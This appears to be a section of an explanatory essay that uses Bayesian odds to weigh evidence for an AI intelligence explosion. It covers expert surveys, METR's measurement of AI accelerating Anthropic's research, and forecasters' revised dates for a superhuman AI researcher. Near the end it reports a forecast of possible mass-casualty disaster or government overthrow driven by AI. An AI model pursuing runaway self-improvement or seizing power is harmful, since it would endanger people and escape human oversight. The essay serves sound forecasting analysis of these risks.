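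### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. The calculation starts from odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies by one ratio at a time.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio (illustrative) | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Prosthetics | 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| MOOCs | 1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 1.2 | 0.33 | 25% |
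| AI capability | 2 | 0.66 | 40% |
| AI speeding up AI research | 3 | 1.98 | 66% |

The result of 66% is too high, even if every ratio in the table is right. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing one observation would not help predict the others. But these observations are linked, because AI systems could not speed up AI research unless they were already very capable, and the machine learning that made them capable is also used to drive the cars. Counting the research speed-up therefore already includes most of what vehicles and general capability could add.

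If those two ratios become 1, the odds are 0.25 × 1.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.825, or a probability of about 45%. The estimate drops by 21 percentage points although the facts haven't changed.

Prosthetics and online teaching also overlap with the other trends. Neural decoders are machine-learning systems, and the AI tutors that matched human experts were general-purpose language models. If machine learning had stalled in 2015, implants, tutors and robotaxis would all be worse today. The parts of these fields that don't depend on it, such as electrodes and surgery, have advanced slowly and provide little evidence about AI.

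The answer also depends on the probability a person starts with. With the overlap removed, someone who began at 5% ends at 15%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 77%, so two people could agree about every trend and still disagree about the conclusion. The ratio for the research speed-up matters too. Replacing 3 with 1.5 gives 29%, and replacing it with 6 gives 62%.

The calculation should also include unfavourable evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement. This result is more likely if the speed-up is going to fade. Giving it an illustrative ratio of 0.7 would lower the 45% to 37%.

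### Errors in combining the evidence

Counting one cause several times can produce almost any answer. For example, treating ten products that run on the same language model as ten separate observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raises the odds 1,024-fold.

Choosing only successful trends is harder to notice, because each item on the list may be accurate. Anyone who picks the most celebrated technologies of a decade will find rapid progress whether or not a Singularity is coming, so that progress is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A fair list would also include drug development, where approvals per research dollar have fallen sharply since the 1950s, and US productivity, whose growth has slowed. A list drawn up in 2012 would have mistakenly counted MOOCs as a runaway success.

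The opposite error is to treat a missed date as a refutation. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true and, if it is true, a 30% chance of the runaway starting by a certain year. If that year passes without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 and the 20% falls to 15%. Only someone who had ruled out every later date would have to abandon the hypothesis. But repeated misses count heavily against a forecaster's method, and Good's guess of 1978 is a reason to distrust dates based on argument alone.

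A recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) about the arrival of superhuman AI. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The group later explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later, as can happen when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In December 2025 the group's revised model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the change as a postponement to 2030.

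Within about three months of the postponement, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 back to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but swings of several years in both directions also suggest that the evidence only loosely constrains the date.

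### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Many expected choosing good ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out.

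Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Academics replied that the companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers agreed that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics face pressure too, and one said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

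The interviews are better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal connections and an AI safety training programme, and 14% took part. The interviews also predate the 2026 results.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is later and more confident. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found deep learning. They conclude that a path to an intelligence explosion through software alone is coherent and fits the existing evidence. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, returns to research effort (*r*) stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress.

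They also write that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and say there is little or no direct evidence on how much slow training runs would hold back progress. Several of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and others for institutes that study these risks. Their range for *r* is Ho and Whitfill's, so their conclusion is not wholly new evidence for a reader who has already counted those estimates.

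Broader panels have been more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Claude and a mathematician proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about a year after the forecast, and a computer has checked the proof. The panel therefore seems to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which is a reason to trust its other dates less, though it could still be right about superintelligence.

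The average expert on the panel predicted that, in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could predict this while thinking the scenario itself very unlikely. The panel's report originally presented the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment below *Introducing LEAP*.

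Wording also affected the results of the largest survey of the field, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. It asked some of them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others a similar question about every occupation. Those asked about occupations gave significantly later dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported criticism that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view.

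### METR's forecasting pilot

A small pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for conditional probabilities, from which likelihood ratios can be calculated. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

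The participants then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, a ratio of about 1.03. Both groups thought that AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks would be weak evidence, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

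The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. These figures are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

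The question about a threefold acceleration is still open. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about a twofold acceleration, but it covered only one company and used a different baseline. The last two years that could qualify are 2027 and 2028.

### What company heads say

*2027*, from the newsletter The Random Archivist, recounts how Google's leaders now describe recursive self-improvement (RSI) as having begun. On October 14, 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months.

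In September 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, according to Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of such remarks. In 2025 Altman called artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people at most work, "not a super-useful term". In 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be able to do most or all jobs in "much less than 5 years", but thought AI might take one to five years to spread into office work.

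These people see data that outsiders do not. But they also sell AI, compete for staff and need investors, so they would probably make hopeful remarks whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. Their remarks are therefore weak evidence for one, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Amodei's call for a slowdown deserves somewhat more weight because a slowdown could cost his company money, although a reputation for caution also has commercial value.

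### The forecasts that changed in November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

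All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Eli Lifland's own median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached their dates by several methods:

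| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

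The five methods rely heavily on the same few sources, mainly METR's report and Anthropic's own data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, several of the dates would shift together. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed to predict the November figures, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why. On the other hand, most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

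Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, went further. Speaking for himself, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones describes an overthrow that soon as an outlier view even among the people who fear AI most, who mostly expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. It also points out that these people form a small circle. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, whose extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is one of the most quoted. Both may be right, but their forecasts are not independent, because people in this circle share evidence and talk constantly.

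Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He thinks anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier, because the companies had already published similar figures. If he is right, the size of the November revisions reflects the forecasters' earlier estimates more than the new evidence.

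Skeptical experts accept much of the same data. Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in real research. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they did not determine how much AI contributed. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, but money also buys staff, data and experiments, so the two findings could both be correct.

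Other critics described in Mother Jones expect AI to surpass people in many fields and transform society without runaway growth. They note that recent gains came with enormous increases in money and computing power that may not continue, and that being better at AI research might not be enough to produce explosive growth. One sceptic complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who finds the report convincing, also thinks the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".
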